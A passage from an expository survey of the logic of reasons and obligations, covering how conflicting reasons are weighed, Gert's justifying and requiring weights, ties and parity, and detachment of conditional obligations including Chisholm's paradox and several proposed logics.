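If the reasons do conflict, we need to know which is stronger. Sometimes the more specific reason is stronger. The fact that Tweety is a bird is a reason to think he can fly, but the fact that he is a penguin is a better reason to think he can't. Sometimes the more reliable source provides the stronger reason, so we trust a meteorologist who predicts rain over a passer-by who predicts sunshine. In law and in armies, authority matters. National laws usually override state laws, recent court decisions have more authority than older ones, and a colonel's orders override a major's.

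These sources can conflict. For example, specificity favours an old law about bicycles on one bridge over a new law about bicycles on all bridges, but recency favours the new law.

None of them explains why the child matters more than the dinner. The child's danger is not a special kind of promise, and nobody has ordered you into the water. We have to argue for the priority, for example by saying that the child would lose her life and your host only an evening, for which you can make amends. Nair and Horty consider this kind of argument one of the most important sources of priority. Horty's rules about the club and the law represent such an argument. Pollock's theory cannot include one, because he took the strength of a reason as fixed.

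### Two aunts and an inconvenient wedding

Knowing which of any two reasons is stronger is not always enough to resolve a conflict. In an example from Nair and Horty, a distant relative has invited Max to a wedding at a difficult time of year. Two old aunts whom he likes, Olive and Petunia, will be there. The inconvenience is a stronger reason than seeing either aunt alone, but seeing them both would make the trip worthwhile.

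If we have only the ordering, Max should stay at home, because each reason for going is weaker than the reason for staying. Numerical weights give the right answer, which is that he should go. If the inconvenience has a weight of 5 and each aunt gives him a reason to go with a weight of 3, neither reason is enough alone, but together they weigh 6.

No method that looks only at the ordering of the three reasons can get every case right. Suppose Max is less fond of his aunts, and each weighs only 1 as a reason. The inconvenience still beats each aunt and the two aunts still tie, so the ordering is the same as before. But now Max should stay at home, because the aunts' combined weight of 2 is less than the inconvenience's 5.

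As with the whiskey and the water, we could add a combined reason, that both aunts will be there, and rank it above the inconvenience. Nair and Horty think this mostly shifts the problem to explaining how the combined reason relates to the two separate ones. If it is unrelated to them, their favouring the same trip is a strange coincidence. If it derives from them, we need to know how, and in 2014 Nair and Horty knew of no successful account.

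Using numbers as weights commits us to more than we meant. For a case much like the dinner, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives saving a child a weight of 100 and keeping a promise a weight of 25, only as an illustration. If we took those numbers literally and you had promised five people to join them for dinner, the promises would add up to 125, and it would follow that you ought to let the child drown. We could give the child's life a far larger number or deny that small promises keep adding up, but either way we would be choosing the arithmetic to fit a verdict we had already reached.

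### When adding gives the wrong answer

Suppose you are wondering whether to go for a run, which you would enjoy. Heat is a reason not to run, and so is rain. But on a hot day the rain cools you down, so the two together are a weaker reason not to run than either alone. With invented numbers:

| Weather | Reason to run | Reason not to run, by adding | Reason not to run, in fact | What you should do |
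|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot and dry | 3 | 4 | 4 | Stay in |
| Cool and wet | 3 | 4 | 4 | Stay in |
| Hot and wet | 3 | 8 | 2 | Run |

The usual reply is that heat and rain are derivative reasons, and that we should weigh only the misery they cause. But reasons can also overlap when neither seems to derive from the other. The fact that shooting Vic would cause him pain is a reason not to shoot him, and so is the fact that it would cause him severe pain. If we added these two reasons, we would count some of the pain twice.

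Chris Tucker's *A Holist Balance Scale* (2022) defends the image of weighing reasons on a scale. It responds to objections about context and aggregation. According to the encyclopedia, his principle is that reasons add up if they are fundamental, do not overlap, and support options described in full detail. We must also hold fixed everything that turns a reason on or off or changes its strength.

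Max's aunts probably pass this test. If they were not on speaking terms and Max had to carry messages between them throughout the reception, we would have to work out the weights again. Nair and Horty give a medical example where careless adding would be dangerous. Each of two symptoms is a reason to give a patient drug A, because each suggests a disease that the drug treats. But together they suggest a third disease, for which the drug is not appropriate. The fundamental reason for giving the drug is that it would help, and that reason is missing when a patient has both symptoms.

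One can defend Tucker's principle against almost any counterexample by calling the reasons derivative or overlapping. That doesn't make the principle false, but to use it we have to find the fundamental reasons first, which may be harder than adding them up.

### Reasons that permit without requiring

So far we have assumed that you ought to do whatever the weightier reasons support. Suppose a child is trapped in a burning building, and you can save her only by getting severely burned. Most people think that you may either stand by or save her, and that saving her would be better.

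A single weight for each reason cannot easily explain why you may either suffer burns to save a child or stand by. If the child's life outweighs your burns, standing by is wrong, and if your burns outweigh her life, saving her is wrong, which is absurd. Both acts are permissible only if the weights are exactly equal, and then any small additional reason to save her would make standing by wrong. If the child were holding a small dog, you would have slightly more reason to go in, but the dog doesn't seem to make the rescue compulsory.

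The philosopher Josh Gert proposed that a reason has two weights. Its justifying weight is how good it is at making an act permissible. Its requiring weight is how good it is at making the alternatives impermissible. Avoiding severe burns is very good at making an act permissible, but it hardly ever obliges you to do anything. The encyclopedia illustrates this with the following numbers:

| Option | Reason for it | Justifying weight | Requiring weight |
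|---|---|---|---|
| Stand by | You avoid severe burns | 500 | 5 |
| Save the child | The child lives | 100 | 100 |

To find out whether an option is permissible, we compare its justifying weight with the requiring weight of each alternative. You may stand by, because the justifying weight of standing by (500) is greater than the requiring weight of saving the child (100). You may also save the child, because the justifying weight of saving the child (100) is greater than the requiring weight of standing by (5). If the dog raises both weights for the rescue to 110, both options are still permissible.

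An act is required, all things considered, when it is permissible and every alternative is impermissible. With J for justifying weight, R for requiring weight, and only two options X and Y:

X is required ⇔ J(X) ≥ R(Y) and R(X) > J(Y)

In the original dinner case there is no danger of burns. If each kind of weight is 25 for the promise and 100 for the rescue, both conditions hold, so you must save the child. In the burning building the second condition fails, because 100 is less than 500.

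When there are three options, the weights of reasons may depend on which options we are comparing. In a case from Frances Kamm, you are on your way to meet a friend at a café, as you promised, when you see the child in the burning building. You can save her, go to the café, or stand and watch. Going to the café seems permissible, but standing and watching does not. This is puzzling, because the promise is a much weaker reason than the child's life, and the child's life alone was not enough to rule out standing by.

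The encyclopedia explains that avoiding burns is a reason to watch rather than save the child, but not to watch rather than go to the café, where you would be just as safe. Compared with going to the café, watching has a justifying weight of 0, which the promise's 25 outweighs. So an option can be impermissible because of an alternative that is not itself required.

In *Beyond reasons and obligations*, Knoks and Streit formalize the distinction between requiring and justifying and apply it to a related puzzle, Horton's All or Nothing Problem. Two children are in danger, and you would lose both arms whether you saved one or both. It seems permissible to save neither or both, but wrong to save only one. Weights that depend on the alternative fit this pattern, since losing your arms is no reason to save one child rather than two.

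Sergio Tenenbaum objects that if reasons can justify so much more than they require, people could switch between options arbitrarily. Another worry is that the two weights determine only what is permissible and required, whereas "ought" often means what would be best. Perhaps you ought to send your mother flowers on her birthday, though you are required to send only a card. Daniel Muñoz proposes ranking options by their requiring weight. The rescue then ranks above standing by, 100 to 5, so it is what you ought to do in this weaker sense. An "all-things-considered obligation" should mean a requirement, because otherwise a heroic act would be an obligation whenever it was the best option.

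### Ties and incomparable reasons

Suppose you have mistakenly promised to have a private dinner this evening with each of two identical twins, and both would be equally disappointed if you cancelled. In Nair and Horty's view, neither promise could be stronger than the other.

They contrast this with the case of Jean-Paul Sartre's student during the Second World War. The Germans had killed his brother, and he felt that he ought to leave home and fight with the Free French, but also that he ought to stay and look after his mother. Here too neither reason seems stronger, but it would be odd to call them equal, because duty to one's country and devotion to one's mother are so different.

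We can tell the cases apart by slightly strengthening the reasons on one side. If one of the twins lives a little nearer, you may as well go there, but the student is no closer to a decision if his mother catches a mild cold.

A ranking that records only which reasons are stronger treats these cases alike. Numerical weights represent the student's case even less well, because if neither of his reasons is stronger, their weights must be exactly equal. Ruth Chang suggests that reasons can instead be "on a par", meaning that we can compare them, but not precisely enough to call them equal or slightly unequal. A career in law and a career in philosophy may be on a par, and an extra $100 a year for the philosopher would not change that.

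Parity suits the case of Sartre's student, but Gert's two weights seem to explain better why you may stand by at the burning building. Saving the child is better than standing by, so you presumably have more reason to do it, and then the reasons for the two options are not on a par.

When reasons for belief are tied, you can often suspend judgement. If two equally reliable experts contradict each other, you needn't believe either. You don't have that option with the twins, because staying at home would break both promises.

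### One ought or two

In Horty's logic, we can write one rule for each promise and leave them unranked:

- First rule: you promised Twin 1 → dine with Twin 1
- Second rule: you promised Twin 2 → dine with Twin 2

There are two stable scenarios. One contains only the first rule, whose conclusion conflicts with the second rule, and the other contains only the second. We therefore need a policy for what to conclude when there is more than one.

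| Policy | What follows |
|---|---|
| Accept whatever at least one stable scenario supports | You ought to dine with Twin 1, and you ought to dine with Twin 2 |
| Accept only what every stable scenario supports | You ought to dine with Twin 1 or Twin 2 |

If we accept both oughts, you are in a moral dilemma and will fail to do something you ought to do, whichever dinner you choose. On the stricter policy, you can choose by tossing a coin and do everything you ought to do. You should still apologise to the twin whose dinner you miss, but owing an apology doesn't show that you did wrong.

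In Knoks's models, equally strong rules outweigh each other, so it doesn't even follow that you ought to dine with one of the twins. That seems wrong, because you would then be free to stay home and disappoint both.

For the twins, "one or the other" is sensible advice. It is less helpful to Sartre's student, who already knows that he should either fight or look after his mother, though it does rule out doing neither. People who believe in dilemmas will say that it also leaves out the important fact that he will abandon someone or something he ought to have stood by. Their opponents can answer that he acts against a weighty reason and may bitterly regret it, but that nobody can fairly blame him.

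You can dine with either twin, so accepting both oughts does not by itself imply that anybody ought to do the impossible. That follows when we combine them into a single ought to dine with both.

### How two promises lead to throwing Sam into a canal

We saw closure and joining turn conflicting obligations into an obligation to burn down a restaurant. Nair and Horty show that the same can happen with reasons, even before we reach any verdict. For reasons, closure means that a reason to do something is also a reason to do whatever that entails. Joining means that if you have a reason to do each of two things, and can do both, you have a reason to do both.

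Both look harmless, and we might want them. In one of their examples, somebody with only $15 has promised to lend $5 to a friend tomorrow and to give $5 to charity. A film costs $7, so she ought not to see it tonight. If there is a reason behind every ought, she must have a reason not to see the film, although she never promised not to see it. This reason seems to follow from the two promises and the amount of money she has.

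Now suppose you have promised Sam to meet him for a drink, and have promised Melissa not to.

1. You have a reason to meet Sam, because you promised him.
2. You have a reason not to meet Sam, because you promised Melissa.
3. You have a reason to meet Sam or throw him into a canal, from line 1 by closure.
4. You have a reason to meet Sam or throw him into a canal, and also not meet him, from lines 2 and 3 by joining. This is possible, if you throw him in without stopping for a drink.
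5. You have a reason to throw Sam into a canal, from line 4 by closure.

If we replace "you have a reason to" with "you ought to", the conclusion still follows. Someone who thinks that oughts never conflict can then reject line 1 or line 2. But nobody can reject them in the version about reasons, because reasons by nature can conflict. So we must give up or restrict one of the rules while keeping the conclusion about the film.

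The two policies for stable scenarios block the argument about oughts at different places. If we accept whatever at least one scenario supports, we keep closure but can no longer join obligations from different scenarios. One scenario supports meeting Sam, and therefore also "meet Sam or throw him into a canal". The other supports not meeting him. No single scenario supports both parts of line 4, so line 4 doesn't follow. We can still join obligations from the same scenario, so the pacifist Smith still ought to perform alternative service.

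If we accept only what every scenario supports, we can keep both rules, but we lose lines 1 and 2. The two promises then imply only that you ought either to meet Sam or not to meet him, and anything you do satisfies that obligation. With the twins, the same policy at least ruled out staying at home.

One could also give up closure and deny that a promise to meet Sam is a reason to "meet him or throw him into a canal". This option is appealing, but we would then need another explanation of why a speed limit of fifty is also a reason not to drive at a hundred. Pollock and Horty avoid the version of the problem about reasons, because their theories derive conclusions from reasons without deriving new reasons. In the film example, they don't need a separate reason against seeing the film to conclude that she ought not to see it.

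### Axioms for weighing

Knoks and van der Torre, in *Reason-Based Detachment*, study weighing more abstractly. They treat it as a kind of inference from a set of reasons for and against an act to one of three verdicts: + (do it), − (don't do it) or 0 (evenly balanced). They state twelve principles that a method of weighing might satisfy, and check eight simple methods against them. They don't think every principle is desirable. None of the eight methods satisfies Monotony, the principle that further reasons never change a verdict.

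The principle of Neutrality does seem built into the image of a scale. If we turn every reason for an act into a reason against it, and the other way round, the verdict should reverse. A method fails this test if it ignores all the reasons against an act once there are a hundred reasons for it.

Another principle, Polarity Monotony, requires that adding a reason in favour never changes a verdict of +. One of the eight methods violates this seemingly obvious principle. It gives an act the verdict + only if every reason for the act is stronger than every reason against it. Suppose your promise to dine is a stronger reason than the rain, so the verdict on going is +. You then learn that the host has a decent bottle of wine, which is another reason to go. The verdict is no longer +, because the wine is a weaker reason than the rain.

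In Knoks and van der Torre's version of the example, heat and rain are each a reason not to go jogging, but together they make it rational to go. If those are the only two reasons, the case violates two plausible principles, Polarity Monotony and Unanimity. Unanimity requires that if all the reasons favor one verdict, that verdict holds. We can preserve Unanimity by counting the pleasure of running as another reason, and Polarity Monotony by weighing how miserable the run would be instead of the weather.

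Three of the eight methods use an ordering of reasons, and all three imply that Max should miss the wedding. *A Principle-based Analysis for Numerical Balancing*, a follow-up by Knoks, Shao and colleagues, gives reasons numerical weights and introduces a principle that helps explain this mistake. According to the principle, Union Monotony, if two sets of reasons lead to the same verdict, combining them leads to that verdict too. Max's case is a counterexample. The inconvenience and Olive give the verdict "stay at home", and so do the inconvenience and Petunia, but all three reasons together give the verdict "go". Adding weights violates Union Monotony, as it should, while comparing only the weightiest reason on each side satisfies it and so wrongly gives the verdict that Max should stay at home.

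They also define a principle called Sensitivity, under which any new reason tips an exactly even balance. Adding weights satisfies this principle, which gives the right result for the twins but not for Sartre's student. One way to avoid Sensitivity is to call an act obligatory only if the reasons for it weigh more than twice as much as the reasons against it. Adding 0.5 to one side of a balance of 5 against 5 then makes neither act obligatory. But if one stranger's life weighs 100 and two strangers' lives weigh 200, this method lets you save one stranger when you could just as easily have saved two.

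These results assume that a reason has the same weight in every situation. If weights can change without restriction, hardly any of the methods satisfies any of the principles.

### Formal work on Tucker's two weights

Tucker has developed Gert's distinction into a model with two scales, set out in full in his 2025 book *The Weight of Reasons*. One scale determines whether an act is permissible, and the other whether its alternative is ruled out. These two conditions are the two halves of the formula for a required act.

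De Wit, Knoks and van der Torre, in *Toward a Principle-Based Analysis of Dual-Scale Detachment*, illustrate the model with a choice between saving your partner and saving two strangers. Saving your partner seems permissible, even if all three lives are equally valuable. The model can allow this if your reason to save your partner has extra justifying weight but no extra requiring weight.

They compare methods with one scale and with two, and report that only the single scale satisfies Unanimity and a principle called NoDilemmas. Two scales would violate Unanimity if, for example, your only reason concerning dessert is that you would enjoy it. Every reason then favours having dessert, but you don't have to have it.

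Dilemmas are possible with two scales because two options can rule each other out. Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation*, work out when this can happen. They treat options like arguments in Dung's theory, where one option attacks another if its requiring weight is greater than the other's justifying weight. The permissible options are the ones that nothing attacks. They prove that two options never attack each other if every reason has at least as much justifying weight as requiring weight. The reason is short. If X and Y attacked each other, we would have

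R(X) > J(Y) ≥ R(Y) > J(X) ≥ R(X)

and R(X) would be greater than itself.

In the case of the twins, suppose each promise has 25 units of both requiring and justifying weight. Neither promise rules out dinner with the other twin, but either one rules out staying at home. You must therefore dine with one twin or the other, which is the same result as under the stricter policy for stable scenarios. If each promise instead has a requiring weight of 25 but a justifying weight of only 10, each rules out dinner with the other twin, and nothing you can do is permissible. So in this model, whether you face a dilemma depends on whether promises have more weight in ruling out alternatives than in justifying what you promised. It is not obvious how we could find that out without first deciding whether the case of the twins is a dilemma.

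With three or more options, weights that depend on the alternative could also let A rule out B, B rule out C, and C rule out A, leaving no permissible option. Yu and colleagues prove that at least one option stays permissible if there are finitely many options, if no reason requires more than it justifies, and if the reasons and their weights are the same against every alternative. Kamm's case doesn't meet the last condition, because avoiding burns counts in favor of watching only when the alternative is the rescue, but saving the child and going to the café are still both permissible.

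They also propose choosing the permissible option that is permissible by the largest margin. Their example is a judge who must award custody of a child to one parent. The child's stronger bond with the father has a justifying weight of 7 and a requiring weight of 3, and the better schools near the mother have a justifying weight of 6 and a requiring weight of 2. Awarding custody to either parent is permissible, but the margin is 7 − 2 = 5 for the father and 6 − 3 = 3 for the mother, so the judge should choose the father.

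This rule gives a strange result in the burning building case. Standing by is permissible by a margin of 500 − 100 = 400, and saving the child by only 100 − 5 = 95, so the rule ranks standing by higher. Muñoz's ranking by requiring weight puts the rescue first. The margin seems to measure how easily you could defend your choice against a charge of wrongdoing, and people usually admire a rescuer for doing more than avoiding wrongdoing.

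## Deriving an obligation from a conditional one

Many obligations come with a condition, such as "if you miss the dinner, you ought to apologise". Before such an obligation can guide anyone, we have to get from O(B/A), which means that given A it ought to be that B, to the plain obligation OB. Logicians call this step detachment and distinguish two rules for it:

- Factual detachment: from O(B/A) and A, infer OB.
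- Deontic detachment: from O(B/A) and OA, infer OB.

People routinely use both forms of detachment. Saint-Croix and Thomason, in *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts*, illustrate factual detachment with a game in which Jones wins money by picking a face card. If the left card is a queen, he ought to choose it. Once we learn that it is a queen, we conclude that he ought to choose it, and it is hard to see what other use the conditional could have. Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent, in *Deontic Explanations in Åqvist's Systems* (2025), point out that without some form of detachment, people could never turn their conditional obligations into unconditional ones and act on them.

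Deontic detachment matters for planning. If you ought to be at dinner by eight, and if you are going to be there by eight you ought to leave home at seven, then you ought to leave at seven. Factual detachment can't replace this inference, because it yields the obligation to leave at seven only if you will in fact be there by eight. With factual detachment alone, someone who had decided to stay at home would have no obligation to leave.

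Factual detachment needs some restriction even when used alone. It yields an obligation to dine from P and "if you promised, you ought to dine", whatever else is true, including T and C. The two rules also conflict in a puzzle that Chisholm published in 1963.

### Chisholm's paradox

Slightly reworded, Chisholm's example consists of four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
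3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

There is nothing strange about this situation. The sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. But with h for "Jones goes to help" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming", the two detachment rules produce a contradiction:

1. O(h), O(t/h), O(¬t/¬h) and ¬h, from the story.
2. O(t), from O(t/h) and O(h), by deontic detachment.
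3. O(¬t), from O(¬t/¬h) and ¬h, by factual detachment.
4. A contradiction, because O(t) and O(¬t) are never both true in standard deontic logic.

The sentence about not telling them expresses a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies when someone has violated another obligation. Duties to apologise or pay compensation have the same form, so a logic that cannot handle the Jones example will be of little use in ethics or law.

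*Chisholm's Paradox Revisited* (Won 2021) goes through the four ways we might try to build conditional obligations out of O and the "if … then" of classical logic. This "if … then", written →, is true whenever its first part is false or its second part is true.

| "If he goes, he ought to tell" | "If he does not go, he ought not to tell" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(h → t) | ¬h → O(¬t) | Contradiction |
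| h → O(t) | ¬h → O(¬t) | ¬h alone entails h → O(t) |
| O(h → t) | O(¬h → ¬t) | O(h) alone entails O(¬h → ¬t) |
| h → O(t) | O(¬h → ¬t) | Both of these entailments |

The last three rows avoid the contradiction but make at least one of Jones's conditional duties redundant. If h → O(t) follows merely from the fact that he stays at home, so does "if Jones goes, he ought to burn down his neighbours' house".

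### Keeping only one of the rules

Most logicians therefore treat O(B/A) as a basic notion and must then decide which rule governs it. *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* (Loewer and Belzer 1983) compares two systems, each of which keeps one of the rules.

David Lewis ranked possible worlds from better to worse and counted O(B/A) as true when B holds in the best of the worlds where A holds. Deontic detachment is then valid. If Jones helps in the best worlds, and tells his neighbours in the best of the worlds where he helps, then he tells them in the best worlds. Factual detachment fails, because the actual world may not be one of the best. So on Lewis's account Jones ought to tell his neighbours that he is coming, even if he stays at home. He does tell them in the best worlds, but this is bad advice if he isn't going, since the neighbours would wait for him.

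Azizah al-Hibri kept factual detachment and dropped deontic detachment, so in her system Jones ought not to tell them. Loewer and Belzer object that Jones then never has an obligation to tell them, even earlier in the day when he could still go. Her conditionals are also of limited use. She meant them to express obligations that nothing can defeat, so you have to know what you ought to do before you can accept one. For example, if you promised to dine but ought to save a child instead, then "if you promised, you ought to dine" is false.

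Loewer and Belzer suggest that Lewis's logic describes prima facie obligations and al-Hibri's describes actual ones. Alchourrón (1996), in *Detachment and defeasibility in deontic logic*, set out a logic with both. It uses a defeasible conditional, A > B, which can be true even though "if A and C, then B" is false. We can then define two kinds of conditional duty:

- Defeasible duty: A > OB.
- Indefeasible duty: A ⇒ OB, where ⇒ means that A cannot be true without OB being true.

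Only indefeasible duties allow factual detachment. They also hold no matter what is added to their condition, whereas an addition can defeat a defeasible duty, such as the duty to keep a promise. *Detachment and defeasibility in deontic logic* treats an unconditional prima facie duty as a defeasible duty whose condition is always true.

If both of Jones's conditional duties are indefeasible, then ¬h and ¬h ⇒ O(¬t) give us O(¬t). From O(h) and h ⇒ O(t), we get only O(O(t)), which means that it ought to be that Jones ought to tell them. That does not contradict O(¬t) unless we add a rule for dropping the outer O. If the duties are defeasible, as most everyday duties are, we can't detach any obligation from them until we know that nothing defeats them, and the definitions provide no way to establish that.

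### Time and what is settled

In Loewer and Belzer's own solution, Jones has both obligations, but at different times. Until the last train leaves, he ought to go and ought to tell his neighbours he is coming. Once he has missed it, he ought not to tell them. Obligations often change like this. Loewer and Belzer were obliged to finish their paper by 1 August 1981, until the editor extended the deadline.

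To make this precise, they rank whole histories of the world instead of worlds at a moment. At any time, your actual obligation is to bring about one of the best histories that are still open. A fact is settled at a time if it holds in every history that is still open then. You have an actual obligation at time t to do B if four conditions hold:

1. O(B/A).
2. It is settled at t that A.
3. B is still possible at t.
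4. A is "ethically sufficient" for B, meaning roughly that no other fact matters to whether B is obligatory or forbidden.

This is a restricted form of factual detachment. For deontic detachment, we replace the second condition with an actual obligation at t that A.

The last condition deals with defeaters. On an ordinary evening, your promise may be ethically sufficient for dining, but it isn't when a child is drowning. Loewer and Belzer mention the court case *Riggs v. Palmer*, about a young man whose grandfather had left him money in a valid will. The will was a reason to let him inherit, but the court decided against him because he had murdered his grandfather. Loewer and Belzer also use the condition against John Searle, who tried to derive an "ought" from the mere fact that someone had made a promise. Following Jaakko Hintikka, they reply that the derivation needs the further premise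 that nothing else is relevant, and that this premise is a value judgement.

Loewer and Belzer's logic awkwardly implies that whatever is settled ought to be the case. Once the last train has gone, Jones can no longer help, so it ought to be that he does not. They acknowledge a much more disturbing example, that it now ought to be that Hitler murdered millions of Jews in the 1940s. They explain that this "ought" is for deliberation, where we consider only what can still happen. To judge the past, we need another "ought" that applies to an earlier time, when things could have gone differently. In that sense, Jones ought to have gone.

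A more serious worry is that not every case like this depends on time. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot's regulations for a holiday cottage have the same structure as Jones's duties, but they don't depend on when anything happens.

### Detaching unless something blocks it

Requiring ethical sufficiency is like the requirement reading of "unless", because we must establish that we have left out nothing relevant. *A Deontic Logic Framework Allowing for Factual Detachment* (Straßer 2009) is closer to the default reading. In its "adaptive" logics, a line of a proof can rest on the condition that nothing blocks a particular detachment. If we later derive that something does block it, we mark the line as withdrawn.

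Straßer also distinguishes two kinds of detached obligation. An instrumental obligation tells you the best thing to do now, leaving aside any duties you have already violated. A proper obligation is one that still binds you, even if you have violated it. For Jones, part of the proof looks like this:

| Provisional conclusion | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Instrumental obligation to help | Withdrawn, because he does not go |
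| Proper obligation to help | Stands |
| Instrumental obligation not to tell | Stands |

Which obligations we can detach depends on how the conditional duty relates to the rest of the case:

| Kind of duty | Instrumental obligation? | Proper obligation? |
|---|---|---|
| You have violated it | No | Yes |
| The case is an exception to it | No | No |
| It applies after a violation and is incompatible with the original duty | Yes | No |
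| It applies after a violation and is compatible with the original duty | Yes | Yes |

Apologising for a broken promise belongs in the last row, because apologising is compatible with keeping the promise. In the standard example for the row above, Doe ought not to kill his mother, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. Paul McNamara finds it absurd that Doe's decision to commit a murder he could easily avoid should oblige him to commit a gentle one. On Straßer's account, Doe's proper obligation is still to refrain from killing her, and killing her gently is only an instrumental obligation.

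Jones's duty not to tell is harder to classify. It is compatible with helping, since he could turn up unannounced, but not with both helping and telling. Its classification therefore depends on whether he has a general duty to tell, which in turn depends on deontic detachment. In one of Straßer's logics, which has an ordinary form of deontic detachment, Jones has proper obligations to help and to tell. In another, which has a more restricted form, he has proper obligations to help and not to tell. In both, he has the same instrumental obligation not to tell.

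Straßer leaves the choice between them to the reader. The choice does not affect what Jones should do now, but it may affect what we blame him for. If he stays at home and keeps quiet, it would be odd to reproach him both for not helping and for not saying he was coming. That favours the logic with restricted deontic detachment.

For Straßer, a new circumstance creates an exception rather than a violation only if the circumstance itself is permissible. In the dinner example, your host's threat was not permissible, so on a literal reading it creates no exception and you still have a proper obligation to dine. We can avoid this result by asking only whether *you* did anything wrong in bringing the circumstance about.

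### Letting arguments compete

In *A structured argumentation framework for detaching conditional obligations*, Beirlaen and Straßer (2018) use both detachment rules freely to build arguments from prima facie conditional obligations to all-things-considered obligations. They then work out which arguments survive attack, as in Dung's theory. A settled fact attacks any argument that relies on an obligation the fact makes impossible to fulfil, and arguments for contradictory obligations attack each other.

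If it is settled that Jones does not go, the main arguments are these:

| Argument | What attacks it | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| It is settled that he does not go | Nothing | Yes |
| He ought to help | The settled fact | No |
| He ought to help, so he ought to tell | The settled fact, and the argument against telling | No |
| He does not go, so he ought not to tell | The argument for telling | Yes |

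The argument against telling survives because the settled fact defeats its only serious rival.

Suppose Jones is not going to help his neighbours, although he still could. Nothing attacks the conclusion that he ought to help. But the arguments for and against telling them he is coming attack each other, and neither takes priority, so we can accept neither. This answer is cautious, given that Jones could still telephone his neighbours and go to help.

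The basic system also can't decide between keeping your promise and saving the drowning child. Beirlaen and Straßer can resolve this conflict by giving each conditional a priority, perhaps after weighing the reasons, and ranking each argument by its lowest-priority conditional. The argument for saving the child then defeats the argument for keeping the promise. Neither kind of attack fits the threat, because the threat doesn't make dining impossible or wrong.

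Beirlaen and Straßer also consider whether to detach an obligation that leads to trouble later. Suppose you have invited Peggy to a party, and it would be too awkward to withdraw the invitation. If you invite Peggy, you ought to invite her friend Quincy. If you invite Quincy, you ought to invite Ruth. But if you invite Ruth, you ought not to invite Peggy. The basic system detaches the obligations to invite Quincy and Ruth, and rejects only the last step. A more cautious version treats the whole chain as doubtful and detaches neither obligation. This seems too cautious about Quincy, who did nothing to cause the problem.

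### Oughts as rules and oughts as verdicts

When it is settled that Jones does not go, Beirlaen and Straßer's system no longer implies that he ought to help. This is reasonable if helping was merely the best way to spend his weekend. But if he is a firefighter, we would say that he still has a duty to help and is violating it. Won thinks this is the natural reading of a contrary-to-duty case, and that an adequate theory must meet three requirements:

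- Jones still has his original duty, which he violates.
- He also has a new obligation not to tell his neighbours he is coming.
- These do not pull him in different directions.

Won argues that theories that rank possible worlds, as Lewis's does, can meet any two of these requirements but not all three. If the actual world need not be among the best, Jones can violate a duty, but we can't infer his new duty from the fact that he stays at home. If the actual world is always among the best, the inference works, but nobody can violate a duty. If we have both obligations, then in the best worlds Jones helps without telling anyone, which is not what his duties require.

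Saint-Croix and Thomason show that this last problem arises even without conditionals. In another version of their game, Jones chooses a card twice:

| First choice | Second choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Face card | Face card | $500 |
| Face card | Other card | $0 |
| Other card | Face card | $250 |
| Other card | Other card | $350 |

Jones ought to choose a face card first. He chooses the other card instead, so he now ought to choose it again and collect $350. But it is false that he ought to choose a face card first and then the other card, because that pays nothing. Saint-Croix and Thomason explain that once we say Jones chose badly, we consider a smaller set of alternatives, so the two "oughts" belong to different contexts and can't be combined. They defend factual detachment in the same way, arguing that it is reasonable once someone has asserted the condition and we take it for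 granted.

Won instead distinguishes two meanings of "ought", one for stating a rule and one for giving a verdict about what is best in the circumstances. In Won's example, Jane has been called for jury duty but was once the victim of a crime like the one being tried, and she doubts that she could be objective. She can accept the rule that she ought to serve and still conclude that in her case she ought not to.

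Rules rank the possibilities, facts eliminate some of them, and verdicts describe the best of those that remain. Jones's rules rank helping and telling highest. He does not go, which eliminates every possibility in which he helps. Among the rest, staying quiet is better than telling. "Jones ought to help" is therefore still true as a rule, and "Jones ought not to tell" is true as a verdict. We can't combine them because they are different kinds of claim. In Won's logic, some forms of both detachment rules yield new verdicts, but neither yields new rules.

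This meets all three requirements and explains our mixed feelings about Jones. However, Won sets aside rules that have exceptions, so the account does not yet cover a promise defeated by a threat. It also relies on context to show which "ought" a speaker means.

### Explaining a detached obligation

Ciabattoni and colleagues want a logic that also lets us explain why somebody has an obligation. Their main example comes from the European Union's data protection law and has the same structure as Chisholm's. A company ought to process personal data lawfully. If it processes them lawfully, an agreement with the customer obliges it to keep them, and if it processes them unlawfully, it ought to erase them. The company has processed some data unlawfully, so the logic should let us derive that it ought to erase those data and explain why.

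Three systems by Lennart Åqvist, like Lewis's, rank possible worlds and lack factual detachment, but they do allow detachment when the condition is settled. Adding the premise that the unlawful processing is settled does not help, however, because deontic detachment still produces an obligation to keep the data. Two of the three systems then become inconsistent, and in the weakest one every unconditional obligation follows.

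The source of the trouble, they think, is that "B is obligatory" can mean that it is obligatory given no information about the world, given complete information, or given what we currently know. Deontic detachment suits the version with no information, and factual detachment suits the one with current information. They therefore introduce a separate "detached" obligation, labelled with the fact it comes from. B is obligatory in this sense, because of A, when:

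1. O(B/A) holds.
2. A is true.
3. A and B could be true together.
4. A could be true without B.
5. A could have been false.

O(t) means that, if we know nothing about what Jones does, he ought to tell his neighbours. The detached obligation not to tell them carries the label ¬h. The two obligations no longer contradict each other because they use different operators.

To explain an obligation, we look for a set of premises that entails it and contains nothing superfluous. Jones ought not to tell because he does not go, and because if he does not go he ought not to tell. The explanation also includes the relevant possibilities, such as that he could have gone. Because it leaves out his duty to help, it explains what he should do now but not why he should be sorry.

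Ciabattoni and colleagues also let a more specific norm override a more general one, but they do not rank norms in any other way. If the norms are "if you promised, dine" and "if a child is drowning, don't dine", neither condition is more specific, so both obligations remain. To resolve the conflict, we would have to weigh the norms first or give the rescue norm the condition "you promised and a child is drowning".

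### A procedure in four steps

None of these theories gives a complete method for the dinner example, but we can combine them into a workable procedure.

1. **Establish the condition.** For factual detachment, check that A is true, and for deontic detachment, that A itself ought to be the case. Lewis would deny that the truth of A is ever enough. It also helps to ask how the condition works. Parent and van der Torre (2017), in *Detachment in Normative Systems*, contrast obligations to make the best of something "settled beyond repair" with ones like "if the light is on, turn it off". If the light had to stay on, there would be no point in telling anyone to turn it off.
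2. **Look for defeaters.** Al-Hibri's conditionals leave nothing to look for, and neither do Alchourrón's indefeasible duties. Loewer and Belzer want us to establish that no other fact matters, whereas Straßer lets us go ahead until something blocks the inference.
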